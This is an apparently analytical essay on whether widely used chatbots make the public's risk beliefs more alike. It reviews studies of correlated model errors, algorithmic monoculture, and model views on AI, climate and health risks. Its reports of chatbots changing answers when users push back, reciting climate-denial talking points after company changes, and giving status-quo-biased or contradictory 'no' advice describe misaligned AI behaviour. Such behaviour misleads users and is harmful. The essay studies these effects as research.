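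Seeing other people's guesses greatly reduced the spread of the students' guesses without significantly reducing the group's overall error. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, so an official who consulted the group would have been more likely to look for the answer in the wrong place. This effect was stronger when students saw only the average, the condition most like consulting a shared chatbot. The students also became more confident.

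The group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Most guesses were too low, but a few enormous ones pulled the average far above the truth. For the murder question, first guesses averaged 838, and the correct answer was 198. Seeing such a high average led students who had guessed too low to raise their guesses, which brought them closer to the truth. A shared source can therefore improve a crowd's judgment if it errs in the opposite direction from most people's guesses.

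Simon Farrell objected that individual students had become more accurate and earned more money. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this but said it followed from the narrowing of the guesses. The average squared error of individual guesses equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the guesses. If the true flood risk is 50 percent, the five neighbors who guessed 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent have an average guess of 30, which is off by 20. The squared error of that average is 400 and the variance is 200, so the average individual squared error is 600. If everyone moves halfway toward 30, the variance drops to 50 and the average individual squared error to 450. The neighbors are more accurate on average, but the group's estimate is still 30.

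Both sides were right about the data, and which result matters depends on who uses the beliefs. A family deciding whether to buy flood insurance benefits from a smaller individual error. A government that surveys the public, or a market that pools many people's judgments, depends on the group's error.

### When influence helps

Other experiments found more benefit. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, had students discuss each of 16 questions in an online chat for 90 seconds, in groups of 8 to 10. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75 percent of the questions, while students who worked alone did not improve on any. When asked the height of the world's tallest building, students who earned money for their group's accuracy typically missed by 2,093 feet before the discussion and by 948 feet after it. These scores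 measure individual error, and estimates moved closer together on most questions, so some of the gain could be the automatic kind that Rauhut and colleagues described. But the students could also give each other reasons, which they would not get from an average alone.

How social influence affects a group's accuracy also depends on the structure of the network. In an experiment by Becker and Brackbill, people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Influence improved the group's estimates when everyone had an equal voice. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, it made them worse in centralized networks, where a few people had most of the influence. A network in which everyone consults the same chatbot is about as centralized as possible. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* cites later studies of decentralized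 networks in which peers reduced one another's biases about climate change and the risks of smoking.

Centralized influence sometimes works better than equal influence, however. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one in Zurich. Equal influence worked better when initial guesses roughly followed a bell curve. Concentrated influence worked better when a few guesses were extremely high, because those guesses dominate a plain average and a central person is unlikely to have made one of them. Guesses were skewed this way in most of the tasks. People's estimates of how many deaths a hazard causes can also be absurdly high, so a shared adviser with a roughly correct figure could help most with those estimates.

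### What the model leaves out

Uptake varies between people and with their starting beliefs. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans how likely it was that people in photographs were over 21, then showed them an AI system's verdict and let them revise their estimates. Across 60,252 judgments, a rule that closes a fixed share of the gap, much like the one used here, fit better than a version of Bayes' rule. But participants hardly moved when the verdict confirmed an extreme belief. The system said only that a person was "more likely" over or under 21, and chatbots often answer in words too. If a chatbot says only that a flood is likely, calm residents may become more worried while very worried ones do not change. Average worry would then rise by more than the model implies for an answer in the middle of the scale.

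Differences in how much people adopt the adviser's answer also tend to widen the spread of beliefs, as partial reach does, because someone who ignores the answer keeps their original belief, just like someone who never asked. In an experiment on judging news, Lu and colleagues found that most people gave the AI system less weight than its accuracy justified, while a minority followed it almost automatically.

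People who ask the chatbot are unlikely to be a random sample. If the 40 percent who ask about floods are the most worried residents, with an average belief of 50, an answer of 10 lowers the town's average by 4.8 points instead of 2.4. If their beliefs are already close to the chatbot's answer, they hardly change.

The model also covers a single consultation. Someone who closes 30 percent of the remaining gap between their belief and the adviser's each time will have closed 83 percent of the original gap after five consultations, if their belief doesn't drift back in between. A small effect in a one-off experiment could therefore add up to a large one over a year, or it could fade before the next conversation.

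People also talk to each other. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which everyone repeatedly averages their neighbors' beliefs with the output of an AI system that learns from the population. In the model, everyone eventually holds the same belief with or without the AI system, which affects only what that belief is. Real populations do not reach complete agreement, but the result suggests that their beliefs would become somewhat more alike even without AI.

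Finally, the model treats a belief as a number. That works for a belief about the chance of a flood, but much of risk perception is dread, and nobody knows whether dread moves a fixed share of the way toward what a chatbot writes, as the model assumes beliefs do.

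## How similar the errors of different language models are

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can make decisions worse without a comparable disaster, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than whatever it replaced.

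### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

Suppose three people apply and one of them is outstanding. (The numbers here are invented.) Each firm's recruiters rank that person first 70 percent of the time and last the rest of the time, and the two firms' recruiters make their mistakes independently. The algorithm ranks the same person first 85 percent of the time and last otherwise. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant then depends on what both firms do:

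| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm uses its recruiters | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each firm then has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 45.5 percent if both had kept their recruiters. With recruiters ranking independently, the applicant has two chances to be noticed, and at least one firm notices them 91 percent of the time. When both firms use the algorithm, they miss the same applicants, so the figure falls to 85 percent.

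The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small or absent. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, it is about 4 percent of the total value of the people hired. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. With two firms, a much more accurate algorithm leaves both better off, and under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

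Any number of people can hold the same correct belief, whereas only one firm can hire a given applicant. Someone who learns the local flood risk from an accurate chatbot loses nothing when the neighbors learn it too, so the trap in the table doesn't apply to beliefs. The gap between 91 and 85 percent remains because, as in the tap-water example, people who all rely on one source can't catch each other's mistakes.

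### Matching wrong answers

All of this assumes a single algorithm, but the public uses several competing chatbots. The more strongly their errors correlate, the closer their combined effect is to that of a single algorithm.

Two good models agree most of the time because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, this happened 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. On both leaderboards, almost every pair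 of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points. On both leaderboards, the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is the most worrying result for public beliefs, because competition pushes every developer toward greater accuracy.

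The researchers also had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of this exclusion may reflect good judgment, though, because 20 perfect recruiters would all interview the same quarter of the applicants and reject the rest.

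### Three forecasters or one

Risk is usually a matter of probability rather than a choice from a fixed list of answers, as in an exam. Spiro tested the models' probability forecasts directly. In the first of three studies (in the other two, Spiro looked for the models' errors in human forecasts), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already resolved. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a forecast of 0.7 for something that never happened is an error of +0.7.

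The pairwise correlations between the three models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Some models' training text may have included the outcomes, so Spiro also removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty, which raised the mean slightly to 0.78. With a mean of 0.77, the formula for the effective number of sources gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, though Spiro gives 1.3. By this measure, averaging the answers of all three models is little better than consulting one.

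However, the measure is flawed because both errors in each pair are calculated by subtracting the same outcome, which makes them correlate even if the forecasters have nothing else in common.

Two strangers' forecasting errors can be correlated simply because neither person is certain. Suppose they forecast the same questions, half of which resolve "yes". Each gives 65 percent on average when the answer turns out to be yes and 35 percent when it turns out to be no, and their forecasts vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both are then on average 35 points too low on "yes" questions and 35 points too high on "no" questions, so their errors correlate at 0.75. Each has an average squared error of 0.16, about the same as the most accurate of Spiro's three models.

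Together, these strangers provide far more information than any one of them. The average forecast of a hundred such people would be very close to either 65 or 35 percent, and anyone who knew the pattern could use that average to predict how almost every question would resolve. The effective number understates this information because it measures only how much plain averaging reduces the error. I chose the strangers' numbers to illustrate the point, so the example does not show that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini judged independently, but it does show that a correlation of 0.77 could come largely from ordinary uncertainty.

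A fair test would calculate the same correlation for human forecasters on the same questions. Spiro instead compares the models with a typical human range of 0.1 to 0.3, citing *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). That research concerns judgments of facts such as next quarter's unemployment rate, which do not share a 0-or-1 outcome. The errors of human-built forecasts can also have correlations well above 0.3. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) studied predictions of American economic output from four major forecasting organizations. They noted that errors in economic forecasts are often highly correlated, and they used a correlation of 0.7 as their starting assumption.

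All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On a question such as whether a virus will reach a new country by June, that means overstating the danger. Some of this could be caution, since a forecaster who hedges toward 50 percent will overestimate "yes" on any set of questions that mostly resolve "no".

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all three of Spiro's models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions with checkable answers. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. These figures are not comparable with 0.77, because Chen scored each answer only as right or wrong. On the harder benchmark, errors were barely more correlated between models from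 the same company (0.40) than between models from different companies (0.38).

Average correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models are wrong at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to a larger pool of 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent, compared with about 2.3 percent predicted from the pairwise correlations. When models had to write out answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, all of them failed on 12.7 percent of the questions. Writing out an answer is closer to what a chatbot does for a worried user.

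*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a similar pattern in a different task, picking the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, and six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The errors of leading models and weaker open models correlated at only 0.07.

Numerical estimates are closer to what people want to know about a hazard. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 small open models for quantities whose exact values nobody can look up. All of the models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. After the researchers removed this trend, the models' errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. If the trend extends to death tolls, such models would exaggerate the number of deaths from most individual causes, but chatbots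 with web search can look those figures up.

Language models seem to make especially similar mistakes on questions that require specialized local knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A user who checked one chatbot against several others would often have found them making the same legal error.

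Some models are much less alike than others. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of a cluster of eight models correlated at 0.90 across 62 tasks, but those of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports a forecasting test in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities on 113 questions, while Grok 4's were noticeably different. All the models read the same background research before answering, which probably made their answers more alike than in ordinary use.

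Some very high correlations between models' errors partly reflect how the errors were measured. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), a Claude model and two Gemini models estimated how strongly certain variables predict an outcome, and their errors correlated above 0.95. But all three were scored against a reference that consistently differed in the same way from the most natural reading of the question. When the researchers removed that shared discrepancy, the correlations fell on real datasets but persisted in an artificial test.

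### Similar answers when nothing is right or wrong

Many questions about risk, such as how a parent should think about a new vaccine, have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of this general kind, 50 times each, and used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

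Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time metaphor test with 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river. They still considered it unproven that models' answers are unusually similar in general. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally differ in topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also passed the original study's 0.8 threshold for similarity. Real pairs of answers passed it two or three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics. Neither team collected answers from people, who might well compare time to a river too.

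### What counts as independent

The same problem affects the exam results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that agreement between models can be called excessive only relative to an assumption about how independent models would behave. Garg and Raghavan had both helped to raise the concern earlier, Garg in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Raghavan with the hiring model.

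Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose two students who have no contact take an exam with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and each gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones right. Both score 60 percent. If every question were equally hard, two independent students with that score would both be right or both be wrong on 52 percent of questions. These two match on 70 percent, because both tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

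Jo and colleagues used the models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was and how likely models were to choose each wrong option. After they adjusted for both, most of the excess agreement on the Helm data disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Some excess agreement remained on the Hugging Face data, where the models clustered more by developer than by what they were good at.

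It is too early to conclude that the Helm models are independent. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, those models also seemed unrelated, though they very likely share designs and training data. Without other models for comparison, a question that they all get wrong because of a shared blind spot looks like a hard question. The excess agreement reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when it extends to every model in the comparison. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so they advise researchers to justify their baseline in advance and check whether the result holds under others.

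The choice is easy to overlook in a formula. For example, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses how often the other models give the same wrong answer to estimate how often two models would do so by chance, so a mistake that every model makes counts as expected.

The right baseline depends on what one wants to know about public beliefs. If every chatbot gives the same wrong figure for a vaccine's side effects because the question is hard, their users still all pick up that figure. For the errors users pick up, the relevant measure is the raw rate of shared errors, which is high on most of these tests. But that rate doesn't show whether chatbots make public beliefs more alike than they already were, because people might have made the same mistakes on their own. Finding out requires human answers to the same questions, which most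 of this research lacks.

### Why models might err alike

Spiro suggests that language models make similar errors partly because their training text overlaps. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically how this could happen. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and the training data include no such patient. Every model trained on those data may then miss the danger, and training more models on the same data will not help, because nothing in the data distinguishes these patients from the rest. Another training run may, however, avoid errors that come from randomness in the training process.

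Two models from one company usually share more of their design and post-training than two from rival companies. If those private choices caused most shared errors, models from the same company should make much more similar errors, but in Chen's tests and in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* their errors were hardly more alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Something common to the whole industry fits these results better, and public text is the obvious candidate. Hard or badly written questions would produce the same pattern, though. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that removing questions with suspect answer keys made little difference, but they could not separate shared knowledge from other properties of the questions.

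There is less evidence that post-training makes different models' errors similar. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Wu and others in which models trained on human feedback gave less varied answers, but that concerns variety within one model rather than agreement between several. Post-training can also make models less alike. One of the models that stood out in Aitchison and colleagues' forecasting test was an open model with extra training on forecasting questions. They did not report how it forecast before that training, so its difference could have other causes.

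The third possible explanation is that developers train models on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek both produced the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". One may have learned from the other's output, or both may have learned from the same advertisements. Kim and colleagues found a stronger hint: a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A match that close suggests a common origin, but the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

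To separate these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different text, or give the same base model different kinds of post-training, and then compare the models' errors. Outside researchers can rarely do this with commercial models because the developers keep secret how they trained them.

Whether the errors come from public text or from post-training would affect how public opinion is likely to change. Errors learned from public text are likely to resemble the ones people already make, so chatbots would mostly reinforce existing fears. These errors would change slowly, as the text does. Errors from post-training could be new to the public, and a developer could introduce or remove them in a single update, so only these are likely to change many people's beliefs suddenly and at the same time.

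## What models say about climate change, pandemics and AI

Two models that make the same mistakes on a law exam might still disagree about floods or vaccines, so each hazard needs its own test. A good test compares the models' answers with one another and with the judgment of experts on the hazard. Comparing models with experts is harder for AI, because researchers disagree widely about how dangerous it is. It is easier for climate change, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, publishes how confident scientists are in its findings.

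### The chance of an AI catastrophe

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The wording came from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Each model gave a probability and a 90 percent interval, a range that should have a 90 percent chance of containing the right figure. It also picked the most likely cause from a list of four and added a short explanation. Kauk ran every query five times and averaged the results.

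| | 241 language models (2026) | 1,321 AI researchers (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Models released on or after March 5, 2026 also gave more similar estimates than earlier ones (a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5), but their estimates were no higher on average.

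More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. Kauk calculates that a typical model priced at $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) gives 7.0 percent, while one priced at $16 gives 13.2 percent. If free chatbots run on cheaper models, people who pay may get somewhat more alarming answers than people who don't. Longer reasoning before the answer barely changed the estimate but widened the interval, mostly by raising its upper end.

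The models' answers about the cause were even more alike. Loss of control over AI made up 88 percent of answers and competitive pressure 10 percent, while accidents inside organizations and deliberate misuse hardly appeared. The question's wording may have encouraged this, since "disempowerment" sounds more like losing control to a machine than like a terrorist attack. Kauk had no answers from the researchers about causes to compare with these. Still, a user who asks a chatbot about AI risk is likely to get a particular account of how things go wrong along with the number, and that account may affect how frightening the risk feels more than the number does.

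### How fair the comparison is

The models' figures vary less than the researchers' partly because of averaging. Each researcher answered once, while each model's figure is the mean of five answers, which smooths out random variation. Kauk gives a reliability of 0.54 for single answers, meaning that a little over half of the variation among them came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest from differences between runs. If the same is true at the models' default settings, single answers would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points instead of 4.6. The larger figure is more relevant because a user normally sees a single answer, but it is still a quarter of the researchers' standard deviation.

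Treating a model as the counterpart of one researcher is also odd, because a model learns from the writing of a huge number of people. Its answer may behave more like a group's average than one person's opinion. Suppose someone sorted the researchers at random into panels of 25 and averaged each panel's answers. Those averages would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points (23 divided by the square root of 25), the same as the models', but they would cluster around 16 percent instead of 10. Kauk also suspects that the models' answers reflect an average of what people have written, and 18 percent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

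This helps explain the agreement, but the agreement could still mislead people. Someone who asked three chatbots would probably get an answer near 10 percent each time and might conclude that the matter is fairly settled. Three researchers would probably give very different numbers, leading the same person to conclude that nobody knows.

Ordinary use also differs from Kauk's test, which used a single English prompt that required a number in a fixed format and gave the models no web access. In a conversation, a chatbot might describe the debate in words or look up a recent survey. Kauk also counted every model once, so obscure models had as much weight as popular ones. Weighting by use could move the average in either direction, and it might well reduce the variety of answers further if most people use recent models.

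The age of the human survey matters more for comparing average estimates than for comparing how much estimates vary. AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so researchers' average estimate could easily have moved. But their disagreement would have had to fall by about three quarters to match even the spread among the models' single answers.

None of this shows whether 10 percent is too high or too low. It is above the researchers' median and below their mean, which a minority raised by giving very high figures. Suppose all 1,321 researchers consulted a chatbot that answered 10 percent, and each moved 30 percent of the way to that figure (the uptake of 0.3 used in earlier examples). Their median would rise from 5 to 6.5 percent, their mean would fall from 16.2 to 14.3, and their standard deviation would fall from 23 points to about 16. Their estimates would clearly be closer together, but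 the direction of the shift would depend on whether it was measured by the median or the mean.

Models also show some sign of agreeing about the more everyday dangers of AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* used one prompt to have five models list and rank the risks of AI in a branch of lung medicine. The lists were broadly alike, with inaccurate diagnosis or navigation and excessive trust in automation near the top. Every model included deskilling, the loss of doctors' own abilities, but ranked it lower, although it had been the top research priority in the researchers' earlier survey of specialists. A research priority is not quite the same as a risk ranking, and the researchers call the finding "hypothesis-generating", but it is an example of models agreeing with one another and differing from people in the field.

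### How sure the models are about climate findings

The doctoral thesis *CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE* (City University of Hong Kong, 2025) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT models with expert ratings in the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. It found that the models systematically overestimated the impacts of climate change, especially when the prompt told them to answer as a climate scientist. At least one model did not overestimate, and the thesis used it as a baseline for studying those that did.

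"Overestimated the impacts" can be misread as a claim about severity. According to Tamang's summary of the research, *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (2025), the models rated their confidence in statements about impacts, and the IPCC's ratings were labels such as "medium confidence". Those labels describe how good the evidence is and how far scientists agree, not how bad the impact would be. Someone can be too sure that warming will reduce a harvest and still underestimate how much will be lost.

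Other companies' models make similar errors. For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences from IPCC reports, each with its confidence label, to test whether models could guess the label when it was hidden. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), they gave 300 of these sentences to 14 models. They scored the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", so a bias of +1 means a model was one level too confident on average. Thirteen of the 14 models had a positive bias, though one model's was only 0.01. GPT-4o's was 0.28, and the highest was 0.44.

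The researchers emphasize that models were too confident about statements labeled "low" or "medium". That alone is weak evidence of overconfidence overall, because a wrong guess about a "low" statement can only be too high. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made this error in the 2023 study, yet their average bias across all the statements was close to zero. The positive average biases in the later test are stronger evidence.

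Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model working from memory, chose the right label only 48.7 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and three educated people without climate expertise scored 36.2 percent. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* tested four OpenAI models on the same collection of sentences and found that newer ones such as GPT-4.5 did better than earlier ones. Lacombe and colleagues found that letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer didn't help and made it more overconfident.

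With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3 percent and its bias almost vanished. The IPCC reports are online, so the model could probably find each sentence with its label attached. The result is therefore a poor measure of judgment, but it is encouraging for users, who care whether the answer is right. Shared overconfidence may be mainly a problem when chatbots answer from memory, or when no official body has answered the question in public. Search would also make chatbots agree more, because they would read the same page, but in this case they would agree on the right answer.

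The overconfidence may also have little to do with climate change. *Generics in science communication* reports that models rated scientific conclusions more highly than both experts and laypeople did, across several fields. A model that accepts scientific claims too readily will be as overconfident about a reassuring finding as about the finding that warming threatens a fishery. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving models alarming and reassuring statements with the same confidence label. If the bias were the same for both, calling the models alarmist would be misleading.

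### Concern about the climate, and its price

Attitude surveys come closer to measuring how much worry the models' answers express. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a regular German survey of environmental awareness. The survey had a representative sample of 2,552 people in 2024. The questions included whether climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany and whether people greatly exaggerate its consequences. Nineteen models scored above the German average on the scales for both emotional concern and environmental thinking, and only four scored below it on both.

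The difference was modest. Twenty-two of the models were within one standard deviation of the public's average, a range that covers about 68 percent of Germans. But all 31 were closer to the three more environmentally minded groups in the survey than to the two groups that oppose environmental policy. A model's size and country of origin made no clear difference. A German who thinks the danger is exaggerated would therefore find some disagreement with almost any chatbot, while someone who is already concerned would find little. If uptake were equal, skeptics would move furthest and the range of public views would narrow.

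The models' answers leaned less green when Kunkel and colleagues asked them to estimate, in euros, the damage from emitting one ton of carbon dioxide. The German Environment Agency puts it at 300 euros, but most models gave figures between 50 and 200 euros. Eleven were at or below 100 euros, roughly in line with the price of a European emissions permit, which averaged about 73 euros at auction in 2025. The models may have repeated the market price because it appears so often in text. The official figure also depends on how much weight the agency gives to damage to future generations, so it is partly a judgment, unlike a death toll. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading too much into these answers, since models sometimes handle large numbers badly. Even so, the low estimates do not fit well with a general tendency to exaggerate climate change.

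An earlier comparison, *AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, 2025), covered much more of the world. It gave eight models the questions from a United Nations survey with published results for 72 countries. In general, the models' answers showed more concern about future climate policy and the effects on daily life than people's answers in most countries. The models' answers varied more on what governments are doing now. Llama 3.1's answers showed less concern about daily life than people's answers in most countries.

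On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers), the typical model was 0.34 away from even the closest country, while similar countries were typically 0.13 apart. A single person would also be far from a whole country, so the gap between models and humanity is less remarkable than it sounds. Models tend to put most of their probability on one option, as an individual does, while a country's answers are divided among several. The models were also older and mostly small, and each had to answer with one letter.

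Public writing about climate change may be one source of the extra concern. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) compared about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and from ten American and British news outlets. The IPCC's summaries leaned toward the severe end of the underlying evidence, and the press leaned further, though both stayed within the scientific range. The tilt was similar in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, so a model could pick it up from almost any newspaper. However, the study used language models to score the claims, so its results may share some of the bias they seem to explain.

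Models may not agree about climate change. Both Grok models that Kunkel and colleagues tested ranked among the six lowest for environmental concern. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who calls such systems "really quite malleable". A single company could change what its users read about the climate even if the science had not changed.

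Other studies measure how stable a model's answers are, or what it guesses other people think. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) covers a report on chatbots that changed their answers when users pushed back. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025), models imitated real survey respondents.

### Why a model can warn of danger and still advise against change

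A chatbot that expresses strong concern about the climate may still recommend doing very little about it. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović studied chatbots' advice in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*). According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), they put more than 7,500 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy to at least six models each.

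The policy questions were the most carefully controlled part of ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 in all.

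The chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan in about 70 percent of their answers when it was already in place, but in about 34 percent when the same trade-off was presented as a new plan. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course, but this is a ratio of odds, and the actual rate only doubled. (Odds of 70 to 30 are about 4.5 times odds of 34 to 66, so the published ratio presumably comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios.) Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2 percent of the variation, so users of rival chatbots would tend to get a push in the same direction.

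The bias is toward whatever already exists, which is not always worse for the climate. In the turbine example, repealing the pause would save more emissions. Evidence from everyday advice is also mixed. Chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people in the user's country were already buying them, but the researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating.

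A habit of answering "no" could produce some of the same results. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which Maximilian Maier and colleagues at University College London compared the moral decisions and advice of language models with those of people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call and when asked whether you should stay on it and not help, although the answers contradict each other. The cause may be fine-tuning, a form of post-training, as the headline suggests. In the turbine example, too, "no" is the cautious answer to both the proposal and the repeal.

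This is consistent with overstating a danger. Estimating a hazard means judging how likely and how bad it is, while advice also depends on what an action costs and how strong the case for it has to be. Suppose floods would cause $15 million of damage in a town over the next decade, and a $10 million levee would prevent all of it. A chatbot overestimates the damage at $18 million, but it recommends a change only if the benefits are at least twice the costs. It therefore advises against the levee, even though the true damage is enough to justify building it.

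The two errors could counteract each other in their effect on public opinion. People may judge how serious a hazard is partly by a chatbot's advice, since they expect a serious danger to call for a response. A user who reads an alarming paragraph about flooding and then a recommendation to wait could end up less worried than if they had read only the paragraph. A survey that measured only concern could miss the effect on what people are willing to do. The same problem appears in the range of remedies that chatbots suggest. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarizes a study in which four chatbots proposed small adjustments in response to nine environmental problems and gave little attention to the role of businesses and investors.

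### Pandemics, vaccines and other health risks

The evidence on infectious disease is less direct. *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* compared three models with human experts as judges of public health messages, including some about drug-resistant microbes. The models consistently gave higher scores than the experts did, and their scores barely changed between sessions. The researchers call this a "systematic optimism bias" but caution that the size of the gap is uncertain because some scores were rare or absent.

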